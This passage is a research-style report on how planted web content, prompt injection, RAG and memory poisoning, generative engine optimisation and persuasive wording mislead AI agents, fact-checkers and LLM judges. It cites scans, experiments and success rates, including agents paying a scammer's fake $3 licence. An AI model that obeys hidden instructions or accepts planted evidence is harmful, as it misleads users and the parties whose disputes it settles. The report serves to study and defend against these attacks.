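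The other campaign Zscaler examined tried to get money directly. A fake documentation page for programmers told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Four of the 26 models paid, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini family. Zscaler's test used no real money and set no spending limit.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says the two campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler did not report any losses. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than this scam requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The entry is a small example of bad evidence that nobody planted. If an AI judge were asked whether agents had lost money this way, it could find the entry under the name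 of a respected organisation and answer "yes".

### Whether the practice is growing

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. It first searched for known phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged in its document, and finally had people review the results. A model can sort far more text than people could read, but Khodayari and colleagues warn that a language model used as a detector may itself follow the instructions it is looking for.

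Among the hidden instructions, Google found pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, attempts to turn AI visitors away, and a smaller number of malicious cases. The malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 cases to 33. A single new site could also have produced much of the increase, because one website can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages.

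The 32% figure is even less informative about AI adjudicators, because it appears to leave out the cases most like evidence poisoning. Google's malicious category covers stealing data and damaging computers, while attempts to promote a business fall under search optimisation.

The attempts were mostly crude. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and attributed most of what it found to individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks. It expects more attempts, and more sophisticated ones, because more capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. This means that G is rising and C is falling in the earlier payoff condition. The reasoning is sensible, but the 32% adds little support to the forecast.

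Some coverage claimed much more than Google had. AI News (2026) said that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents. Google had searched the text of pages for instructions, and such a search cannot show whether any agent obeyed them.

A later scan found even fewer serious attempts. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. The scan was done for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. Headers addressed to AI systems had become routine, with 7,959 websites sending one. Almost all of these headers pointed AI visitors to another resource, such as a guide to the site written for them. Only 30 websites sent an injection attempt, and 22 of those were pranks. The following week, Signals Corps reported on such guides from 113,457 websites and found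 injection attempts in two.

These numbers do not show that the practice has declined since 2025, because Andrews looked only at headers and counted websites, while Khodayari and colleagues searched whole pages and counted every instance. No public scan appears to have applied one method to the whole of 2026.

Andrews also placed test headers where three Claude models would find them. The models did not act on the headers by default, but they acted on them in seven of nine runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests a danger for betting platforms, whose contracts often declare one source decisive. A careless author might write a prompt that tells a model to do whatever the source says, when they meant only that it should accept the source's figures.

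### What web scans can and cannot detect

Scans for known phrases probably overstate the share of hidden instructions that are pranks. A prankster can use standard wording and may enjoy the attention, but someone hoping to win a bet or sell fake glasses has a reason to choose words that a filter will not recognise. Some of the 24 attempts on the glasses page disguised their wording, although a scan would have needed to recognise only one of them to find the page. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and say that it may miss implicit instructions, disguised text, languages other than English and anything inside an image.

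Both large scans relied on Common Crawl, which skips pages that require a login and most social media. Google has reserved social media for a separate study. The missing pages are a serious gap for hiring, where a model may read a candidate's LinkedIn profile, and for betting disputes, where people circulate evidence on X and Discord. The doctored screenshot of Emanuel Fabian's email spread partly through replies on X. The scans also miss documents that people submit directly, including the papers and CVs with concealed text. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, gives another example, a US court filing with white text on a white background.

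A website can also show different visitors different pages. Andrews found 139 websites whose headers recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Andrews does not report that these sites gave AI visitors false content, and a site may have an ordinary reason to track bots. But a deceptive site would first need to identify AI visitors, as these sites already did. If a page showed its hidden text only to one company's AI judge, a crawler would not see that text, and neither would a bettor who opened the page to check the verdict.

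Common Crawl publishes roughly one snapshot a month, so it can also miss planted text, which needs to be present only when the judge reads the page. The false edit to the Ukraine war map was gone by the next morning. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found often lasted much longer. Among the pages with archived copies, 93% already carried the text three months before the scan and 66% a year before. This is partly because a snapshot is far more likely to include text that stays up for a year than text that stays up for an hour. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instances in visible parts of the HTML or in hidden page elements were gone.

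Even with a complete archive, these scans would miss most planted content because they look for instructions. Khodayari and colleagues deliberately excluded text that only describes or explains something, because otherwise they would have counted every tutorial. That rule would also exclude a page that falsely reports a missile interception or a peace deal. Such a page may be worded exactly like an honest report and needs no hidden text. Polymarket's news timeline cited such a page, a rewritten Financial Times story about Iran, which a search for instructions to AI models would not be expected to flag.

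## Planted pages and search ranking in AI answers

A false page of this kind can mislead an AI judge only if a search finds it. Marketers, propagandists and at least one journalist have tried to get their own pages into AI answers, and often succeeded. They wanted sales, political influence or a good story, and no payout, job or permission formally depended on what the AI answered. Their results show how planted content reaches a model, but are weaker evidence of how an AI judge with written rules and a list of trusted sources would treat it.

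### From the question to the pages

A chatbot with web search usually turns a question into search queries, gets a ranked list of pages, reads some of them and writes an answer. It may repeat this several times before it replies, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. Someone using an ordinary search engine sees the ranked list and might be suspicious if it showed only obscure blogs and no known news outlet, but a chatbot's summary hides this clue.

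The number of pages behind an answer varies widely. Kota's judges received at most ten pages per question. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, the same question about road bikes three times, and its answers drew on 98 references. A longer list leaves more room for a planted page, but also for pages that contradict it.

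Search systems also favour some websites over others. Baidu's AI summaries cite Baijiahao, a Baidu platform where people publish their own articles, more than almost any other site. An unknown author who publishes there benefits from the platform's standing.

### Questions that few honest pages address

A planted page about a famous event has to compete with newspapers and encyclopaedias, but one on an obscure subject may have no competition. Researchers call a topic a data void when a search for it finds little or no reliable material. Some voids last only hours. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people searching for the town's name found false posts blaming left-wing groups before officials had published anything.

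Guerra and colleagues tested whether a single page could exploit a data void in AI answers. They set up 56 voids, published one page for each on websites ranging from well established to brand new, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers overall, and in 42.3% when it was on a site of medium or high visibility. If the three levels of visibility had similar numbers of trials, the least visible pages appeared in about 8% of answers. So ranking still matters when a page has few rivals. Neither the choice of chatbot nor a sceptical tone in the question made a large difference.

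The 31% includes answers that warned the user about the page. The chatbots attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used, so about 22% of all answers presented it without one. The lower figure is more relevant to an AI judge, although a model can cite a page and still reach the right verdict.

The study assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the topic in the attacker's terms. This ordinarily takes some effort, because few people look up a food supplement they have never heard of. With a betting contract, the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the question is public and the judge has to search for it. Anyone who knew the fixed search phrase in Kota's program could have predicted its queries almost word for word.

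Many contested bets concern small details with little coverage, such as whether Russian troops held one intersection in Myrnohrad or what exploded in a wood near Beit Shemesh. Fabian's post was almost the only public account of that explosion. Few people argue about who won a national election, because thousands of honest pages report the result. Many markets also close soon after the event, when reliable reports are scarcest.

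Small private claims are likely to have even less coverage. If a tenant and a landlord disagree about a broken boiler, no newspaper will have reported on it, and the only pages about it may be ones the two of them wrote. An AI judge that searched the web for more evidence could easily find a page that just repeats what one party had already told it.

### A hot dog contest that never took place

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website about the tech journalists who were best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a championship in South Dakota that he had made up. The article took him 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating the claim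 as fact, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

Almost nothing had been written about the test's subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for it, and nobody had a reason to publish a correction. The test is therefore good evidence about obscure questions but poor evidence about well-covered ones.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the AI still named Germain as champion. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggested that his page had more support by then, because a few blogs had repeated the claim and so had his BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, the first page on a subject nobody else has covered gains an advantage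 over later ones, and publicly exposing a falsehood can make it rank better. One failed attempt is too little evidence to establish either point.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. He also found manipulated answers about health and personal finance, including one that relied on a fake study a company had published about a medical product it sold.

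A criminal case from Oregon involved a similar weakness. US prosecutors accuse a man of posing as a San Francisco 49ers player and, with an accomplice, taking about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. According to a court document that Dupré (2026) quotes in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed his story because they relied on his false social media posts. He also appears to have posted screenshots of one of these AI answers as proof.

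These are allegations, and it is unclear whether he set out to influence the AI or just benefited from it. According to Fortune (2026), the scheme began in February 2022, about two years before Google introduced AI Overviews, so it did not depend on them. But the women checked a claim against the web, as an AI judge does, and mistook information from the man himself for independent confirmation.

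### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network, which Polymarket's AI-written timelines cited, is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network publishes mainly for AI systems. The network produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English-language sites had 955 visitors a month.

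In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Seven months later, the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), which found a much lower rate and attributed the repetition to gaps in honest coverage.

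| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found that chatbots linked to the network at nearly the same rate, but they differ on how often chatbots endorsed what it published. Much of that difference probably comes from the questions and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether each claim was true. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then as if it were true, and then as someone trying to produce misinformation would, sometimes with instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. It also counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a caution.

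An AI judge's questions would look more like theirs, since a contract is resolved by whether something happened. The 5% figure is therefore the better guide to how a judge would have handled these particular claims in 2025, but NewsGuard's test is still useful where an interested party can influence the wording of the question, as on Delphi.

Alyukov and colleagues tested the data void explanation with three groups of questions. Three questions were about famous claims that major news outlets had debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The chatbots never linked to the Pravda network in 96 answers about the famous claims. They linked to it in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers about the obscure details.

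This pattern fits the data void explanation well, although three famous claims are a small sample. The results also differed by chatbot. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the network, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Yet Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Most of the false answers therefore did not cite Pravda, and the network may not have influenced some of them.

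Alyukov and colleagues also argue that the network was not deliberately exploiting voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material on every subject instead of concentrating on neglected ones. This argument is less convincing, because a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill many voids without having to look for them. According to Riddle Russia, a site that analyses Russian politics, the two studies are compatible, since propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. A year later, the experiment by Guerra and colleagues confirmed that people can fill a void on purpose.

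The network's motive has little effect on an AI judge that reads its pages, but it affects the choice of remedy. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research, so that reliable pages fill the gaps. This could work for claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, which matter to many people, but it won't work for claims about a tenant's boiler, because nobody would pay for the coverage.

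Chatbots appear to have become better at rejecting propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that put two questions to six chatbots about each of 15 newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48% in the 2025 audit. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the newer test left out the questions designed to produce misinformation.

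NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results. It counted a page of results as a failure if every relevant link repeated the false claim uncritically. By this measure the chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries did not debunk most of the claims. Google objected that many of the answers scored as failures gave users helpful context and links.

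One of those answers would have been risky in an automated judge. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI began by repeating the report. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a program that reads only the verdict would have missed that caveat.

### The trade in AI recommendations

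Companies that want customers have more use for AI answers than propagandists do, and they can buy help influencing those answers. This service is called generative engine optimization (GEO), a name taken from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, which tested ways to rewrite web pages so that AI search tools would use them more. As Guerra and colleagues recount, adding citations to a page that ranked fifth in the search results raised its visibility in the answers by up to 115%. A page could therefore have a large influence without reaching the top of the rankings. Companies could just as easily use these methods to seek visibility for false pages.

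Tang and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Georgia Tech, studied how the trade works in China. They paid a GEO agency for two articles about a company that didn't exist and noted which accounts published them. They then found more accounts by searching for the names of other clients those accounts promoted, and kept the ones that showed signs of coordination. This gave them 3,755 accounts on three publishing platforms. They analysed 1,985 of these and classed 466,357 articles as paid promotion.

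That total is an estimate because only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the title. Software sorted most of the rest by their wording, and a human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of a sample. The accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, but on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, half of them have nine followers or fewer. Like the Pravda sites, they publish a lot for almost no human audience.

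In October 2026 the researchers asked nine Chinese and American assistants the sort of questions the articles answer, such as which brand to buy. Articles by known network accounts made up 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting every page that mentions the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages will be genuine coverage.

In a larger set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68%. These figures are weak evidence that planted articles nearly make up for a brand being less well known. This part of the study covered only 14 clients, all with long-running campaigns, and the researchers modelled their questions on the titles of the planted articles. Some of these brands would have come up without the campaigns, but the researchers had no earlier answers for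 comparison, and they present the 52% as an association.

The road-bike answers are more telling because they repeated a distinctive phrase. Two of Wenxin's three answers described a ranking of "one king and four queens" among the makers. The network had published 1,185 articles naming the brand it called king, and 51 of the 98 references had the brand or the ranking in their titles. A judge that counted these pages as independent sources would have found strong support for one company's advertisement.

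Most of the network's smaller clients sell ordinary goods and services, but health products account for 17% of the articles about them and financial services for 14%. In March 2026 China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO agency taking just days to get major assistants to recommend an invented product as the best of its kind. The country's internet regulator then launched a campaign against the misuse of AI and listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Tang and colleagues report that the authorities have so far acted against individual agencies and articles.

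Some companies try to influence the assistant's memory instead of its search results. Microsoft (2026), which calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning, described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions. Clicking the button sends the visitor's assistant a request for a summary along with an instruction to remember the company favourably. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: ‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

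These are counts of attempts, and they do not show how many recommendations changed. Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026) reports that Microsoft responded by adding prompt filters and memory controls to Copilot. The simplest protection for an AI adjudicator would be to start every case with an empty memory. Otherwise a page it read in one dispute could affect its verdict in another, and the effect would probably go unnoticed.

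### Clearer writing, paid promotion and deception

Much optimisation is harmless. A company that adds a summary, a date and sources to an accurate page makes it easier for people and models to use. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) defines a GEO attack as the malicious use of the same methods to get a page selected and to influence the answer. This definition depends on the page author's purpose, which a model cannot detect from the text. A filter that rejected every well-optimised page would also reject many honest ones.

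A more practical test is whether readers would judge the page differently if they knew the facts about it. They would if it contained an invented study or a made-up contest, or if a paid advertisement posed as an expert's ranking, but not if the author had only moved the main point to the top. Undisclosed payment can mislead even when every sentence is true, because a buyer who reads ten favourable articles will assume that ten people liked the product. China's Advertising Law covers this case by requiring advertisements to be identifiable as advertisements.

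Google's spam rules mostly target methods. Until May 2026, Google defined spam as content meant to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems to rank highly. It extended the definition on 15 May to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

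Google prohibits practices such as hidden text, paid links that pass on ranking credit, showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see, and mass-producing pages that add nothing for readers. It ranks violators lower or removes them from its results. A network with hundreds of thousands of near-identical advertisements would probably break several of these rules. Germain's hot dog article is harder to classify, because he published a single page openly on his own website and only its claims were deceptive. Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam, but it would first have to learn that the contest never took place.

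Enforcement is also difficult. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on the obstacles to stopping manipulation at its source. Google's policy applies only to its own search, so a page Google removes may remain available to assistants that use another search engine. Penalties may also come too late to deter someone trying to influence an adjudicator. A shop has a reason to obey the rules because losing its ranking means losing future sales, but someone who plants a page to win a single bet would lose nothing from a penalty the following week.

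## Laboratory tests of fact-checkers and judges given planted evidence

Researchers can rarely tell from a live case what an AI system would have answered without the planted page. In a laboratory, they can ask the same question with and without the page. These experiments show that one false document is often enough to change a capable model's answer. But some of the highest success rates come from tests in which the model read almost nothing except planted text, which would be hard to arrange on the open web.

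### One question, with and without a false document

*DRNOISE* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for evidence before answering, illustrates the usual design. The researchers wrote 100 questions with one correct answer each, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. They placed the records needed to answer each question in a large collection of other documents. The agents were tested once with this collection and again after the researchers added one false document per question, such as a short trade review naming the wrong supplier. Nothing else changed, so the difference between the two rounds measures the effect of the false document.

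| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

These are averages of three runs. A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, lost only seven points, but it had answered just 13% of the questions correctly to begin with.

The agents did find true evidence. GPT-5.4, which the researchers examined more closely, retrieved at least one genuine record for every question. But with the false document present, it averaged 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1, perhaps because the document offered a ready answer. When the researchers gave it all the relevant records directly, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false document.

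The design also favours the falsehood, because the false document states its answer outright while the agent has to piece the true answer together from records. When the researchers replaced some of those records with a report that stated the truth just as plainly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. The heavy losses are therefore a better guide to disputes that depend on invoices or delivery logs than to disputes about events that a newspaper has already reported.

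### What counts as a successful attack

An attack's success rate depends heavily on whether the researchers inserted the planted text into the evidence themselves or relied on a real search to retrieve it.

The best-known early figure comes from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 questions from each of three collections, the smallest holding 2.7 million texts, and inserted five false passages per question. The system retrieved the five best-matching passages for each question and gave them to a model. On the smallest collection, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Without the attack, the same system had answered 70% of those questions correctly.

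The model read only the passages the system retrieved, and about 96% of those were planted, so the five planted passages did not have to outweigh the millions of others. When Zou and colleagues let the system retrieve more than five passages, the model also read honest ones and the attack's success rate fell. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks of this type work only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer.

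A single planted passage has a smaller but still large effect. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack on a small Llama model that read five passages per question. With five planted passages, 96 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer, and with one, 60 did. These counts came from searching for the attacker's words, so they included responses that mentioned the falsehood in order to reject it. When a second model judged whether each response endorsed the falsehood, the count for one planted passage fell from 60 to 35.

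Their figures also imply that at least 13 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's words when every passage was genuine. A success rate therefore needs a baseline without any attack, especially for yes-or-no questions, where any ordinary mistake by the model produces the answer one side wanted. Other papers define success differently. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) counts an attack as successful if the search returns a planted text, whatever the model then answers.

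Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, made planted text depend on a real search. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three research agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and noted which pages open to public contributions came up repeatedly. They then simulated a comment of about 13 words on one such page, praising an invented product or business. The agent saw the comment only if its own search returned that page. The success rate is then a product:

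P(success) = P(page retrieved) × P(success if retrieved)

For the agent Co-STORM, the search returned the planted page in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the invented product or business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. A study that gave the model the page directly would have reported the 50.6%. Getting p in the earlier payoff condition would also require multiplying the overall rate by the chance that the verdict survives a challenge.

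Results varied widely by topic. When the agents saw the comment, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in at least two-thirds of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. Searches for weight-loss supplements returned so few public posts that the attack almost never began. The test did not account for the possibility that moderators would remove the comment or that the search engine would leave it out of its short extract.

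Working search systems may add further obstacles. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks lose much of their effect when a system splits pages into pieces and ranks the results a second time. The paper also presents an attack that copes much better with both steps, so they probably do more to make attacks harder than to prevent them.

### Attacks on automated fact-checkers

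Checking a disputed claim is the laboratory task closest to settling a bet. Recent fact-checking systems split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers, which gives them some natural protection against planted evidence. For example, one false claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advert. A planted page might appear to confirm that the letter existed, but a separate search for where the story first appeared would lead to a satirical website.

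*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked two AI fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, both running on GPT-4o-mini. Each system was tested on about 270 real claims that it had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim came with about 820 documents collected from the web. Adding roughly eight planted documents reversed 42% of DEFAME's verdicts and 46% of InFact's. Adding eight times as many raised the figures only to 64% and 60%. Because the models answered with some randomness, a few verdicts might have changed on a second run even without planted documents.

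As in the study by Zou and colleagues, planted documents' share of the whole collection is a poor measure of how much planted text the model read. With eight planted documents among 820, planted text made up 65% of the evidence DEFAME retrieved. It made up only 25% of the evidence InFact retrieved, yet the attack reversed slightly more of InFact's verdicts than DEFAME's. A poisoner therefore doesn't always need a majority of the evidence, at least when the planted text addresses the questions the verdict depends on.

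Planted text that told the system which verdict to give reversed 19% of DEFAME's verdicts and 16% of InFact's. Text that repeated a false claim, or called a true one false, reversed 18% and 15%, respectively.

He and colleagues also found that published explanations help an attacker. Before planting anything, they read each system's reasons for its original verdict and concentrated their false documents on the points that had mattered most. With eight planted documents, this raised the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points on DEFAME and 12 on InFact. With 64, the gain shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points. A betting platform that published an AI judge's reasons and then let it reconsider the case on appeal would help the losing side in the same way. But the reasons would also show honest traders which source had misled the judge, and this benefit seems to outweigh the help to attackers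 where traders have time to object.

He and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the collections. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that attackers could rarely do this to a fact-checker that searches the live web, and it studies attacks that reword the claim instead. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a model rephrase claims using 15 persuasion techniques. The rewording substantially worsened both the search for evidence and the verdicts. A trader can't rewrite a bet that is already open, but the creator of a Delphi market writes its question, and someone asking for a refund usually describes the problem in their own words.

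### Judges that score or compare answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers or to pick the better of two. In tests of these judges, the model usually doesn't search for evidence, and the attacker writes the material it judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and o1 often marked replies with almost no content as correct. The researchers trained their own judge to resist this trick, and it accepted almost none of these replies.

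A few irrelevant characters can have a similar effect. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), one specialised judge accepted 58% of wrong answers, where an answer counted as accepted if any of about 830 such strings worked. Someone with a single submission and no access to the judge would therefore do much worse, but someone who could run the same judge privately could try all the strings first.

Ordinary persuasion also misleads AI judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), every judge tested gave flawed solutions higher scores when persuasive wording was added, even though the content stayed the same. In direct comparisons, persuasive wording could also make a worse solution beat a better one.

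Commercial judges can be manipulated too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on a range of models and also examined a judge that Alibaba offers on its cloud platform. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, reports that conventional attacks failed against Alibaba's defences, but a more elaborate one raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. It also reports that changing the judge's prompt template could shift its robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

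Newer judges seem better at ignoring notes addressed to them, but not at recognising false signs of authority. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers told every judge to ignore claims about grading. A planted note to the evaluator reversed fewer than 5% of correct verdicts for five decision models, and the ordinary models did about as well. For three other decision models, the note reversed between 23% and 49%.

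Fake citations were much more effective, changing about 30% of the verdicts of every ordinary model in the test, including Claude Opus in its reasoning mode. That figure counts every change of verdict, not only changes from right to wrong. Random variation probably explains little of it, since lengthening the losing answer changed at most 6% of verdicts in direct comparisons.

### What models find convincing

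Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, asked models controversial yes-or-no questions and gave them one passage for each side. They ran every pair in both orders and recorded which passage the answer followed. The models favoured passages that closely matched the question and mostly disregarded features that people look for, such as scientific references. When the researchers asked the models which passages were convincing, the replies bore little relation to the passages that had swayed them. Asking an AI judge whether it trusts a page is therefore a poor way to predict how much the page will influence it.

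Two years later, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in much stronger systems. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, they wrote thousands of false documents and kept the 5,933 that five different models all identified as false when asked to check them. They then gave documents from this set to two research agents, each running on three of those five models. The agents adopted the false document's conclusion in 54.7% of their reports when given one such document per task, and never did when given none. When writing reports, the agents often failed to use the models' ability to detect these documents.

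Timing mattered more than the number of documents. The agents adopted the false conclusion in about 40% of reports when the document arrived at the start of the research, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the final version. Adding more false documents made little difference, and the rate peaked at 61% with three. Dahal and Xiong saw a much larger jump, from 60 answers to 96, but their five planted passages were all the model had to read. An attacker seems to gain more from crowding out honest sources than from repeating a false claim.

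Newer systems do respond to how credible a source looks. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the agents adopted 61% of conclusions from apparently prestigious institutions and 46% of those from obscure ones. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini Deep Research, at 54% and 8%. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 followed the false trade reviews on 84% of the questions it could otherwise answer, but on 54% when the same claims came from a hesitant, anonymous forum post. An official-looking audit report misled it no more often than the trade review did.

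In all these tests, though, the impressive source was part of the fabrication. A source's apparent standing helps only if the system can establish who really published the page, and Polymarket's news timelines sometimes failed to do this. The evidence that models can judge reliability without such cues is weak. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

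*Beyond Belief* (2026) suggests that some of AI models' apparent skill at spotting falsehoods applies mainly to well-known ones. Three older models rated genuine news about two points more credible than false claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. Most of that gap disappeared for the two models that also rated newly generated misinformation. The two sets of false texts differed in format and source, so novelty may not fully explain the change. But planted evidence in a live dispute would also be new, and no fact-checker would have written about it.

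The order of the evidence can greatly affect a model's answer. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models multiple-choice questions that they could already answer correctly. When shown only a false passage, the models chose the wrong answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a true passage reduced this to an average of 21.0%, with a rate of 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the true one did. An AI judge could be similarly sensitive to the order of its search results.

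True statements can also mislead. Wang and colleagues tested accurate passages about the wrong year, place or person. When these were the only evidence, they produced the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. Adding the right passage almost eliminated the error. A genuine report of a missile strike on 9 March could cause the same mistake in settling a bet about 10 March, without anyone planting evidence.

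### From the laboratory to a live dispute

Many of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini or small open models, so their results exaggerate the danger for the best current AI judges. But recent models can still be vulnerable. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on simulated legal work with malicious text injected into the material. The attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 58% against GPT-5.4. Some of the most effective attacks made agents conceal a judge's documented conflict of interest.

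Models also tend to accept what their tools return. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, looked up information in a deliberately corrupted database. Each accepted the false data in all 30 of its trials. The test covered only one scenario, about software security, but it resembles a betting contract that names one sensor or website as decisive.

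*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested some of the newest models in November, using agents that save facts from documents. Planted documents succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2% of cases and against the older Llama 4 Maverick in 93%. Part of the resistance came from a general reluctance to save payment details. Of eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, Haiku saved three and GPT-6 Luna saved none. That caution may suit a personal assistant, but an AI adjudicator that treated every submitted document this way would reject honest claimants.

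The laboratory tests also exaggerate the danger in other ways. Most planted text does not have to turn up in a live search, no opposing party points out the false document, and there is no challenge window in which to correct the verdict. In a betting market, someone nearly always stands to lose from a false settlement and has a reason to look for the error, although that person might also plant evidence.

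Some features of these experiments make the danger look smaller. Zou and colleagues picked their questions at random, whereas a poisoner could look for a data void. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do security work, found that a single planted page can be enough in such cases. Laboratory questions also tend to concern facts that a model may remember from training. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the models could answer from memory every question on which they were misled, but a judge asked about an explosion last Tuesday would have no such memory. Finally, many experiments test each piece of text once, but someone with weeks before a market closes could keep testing and revising the text on a published model.

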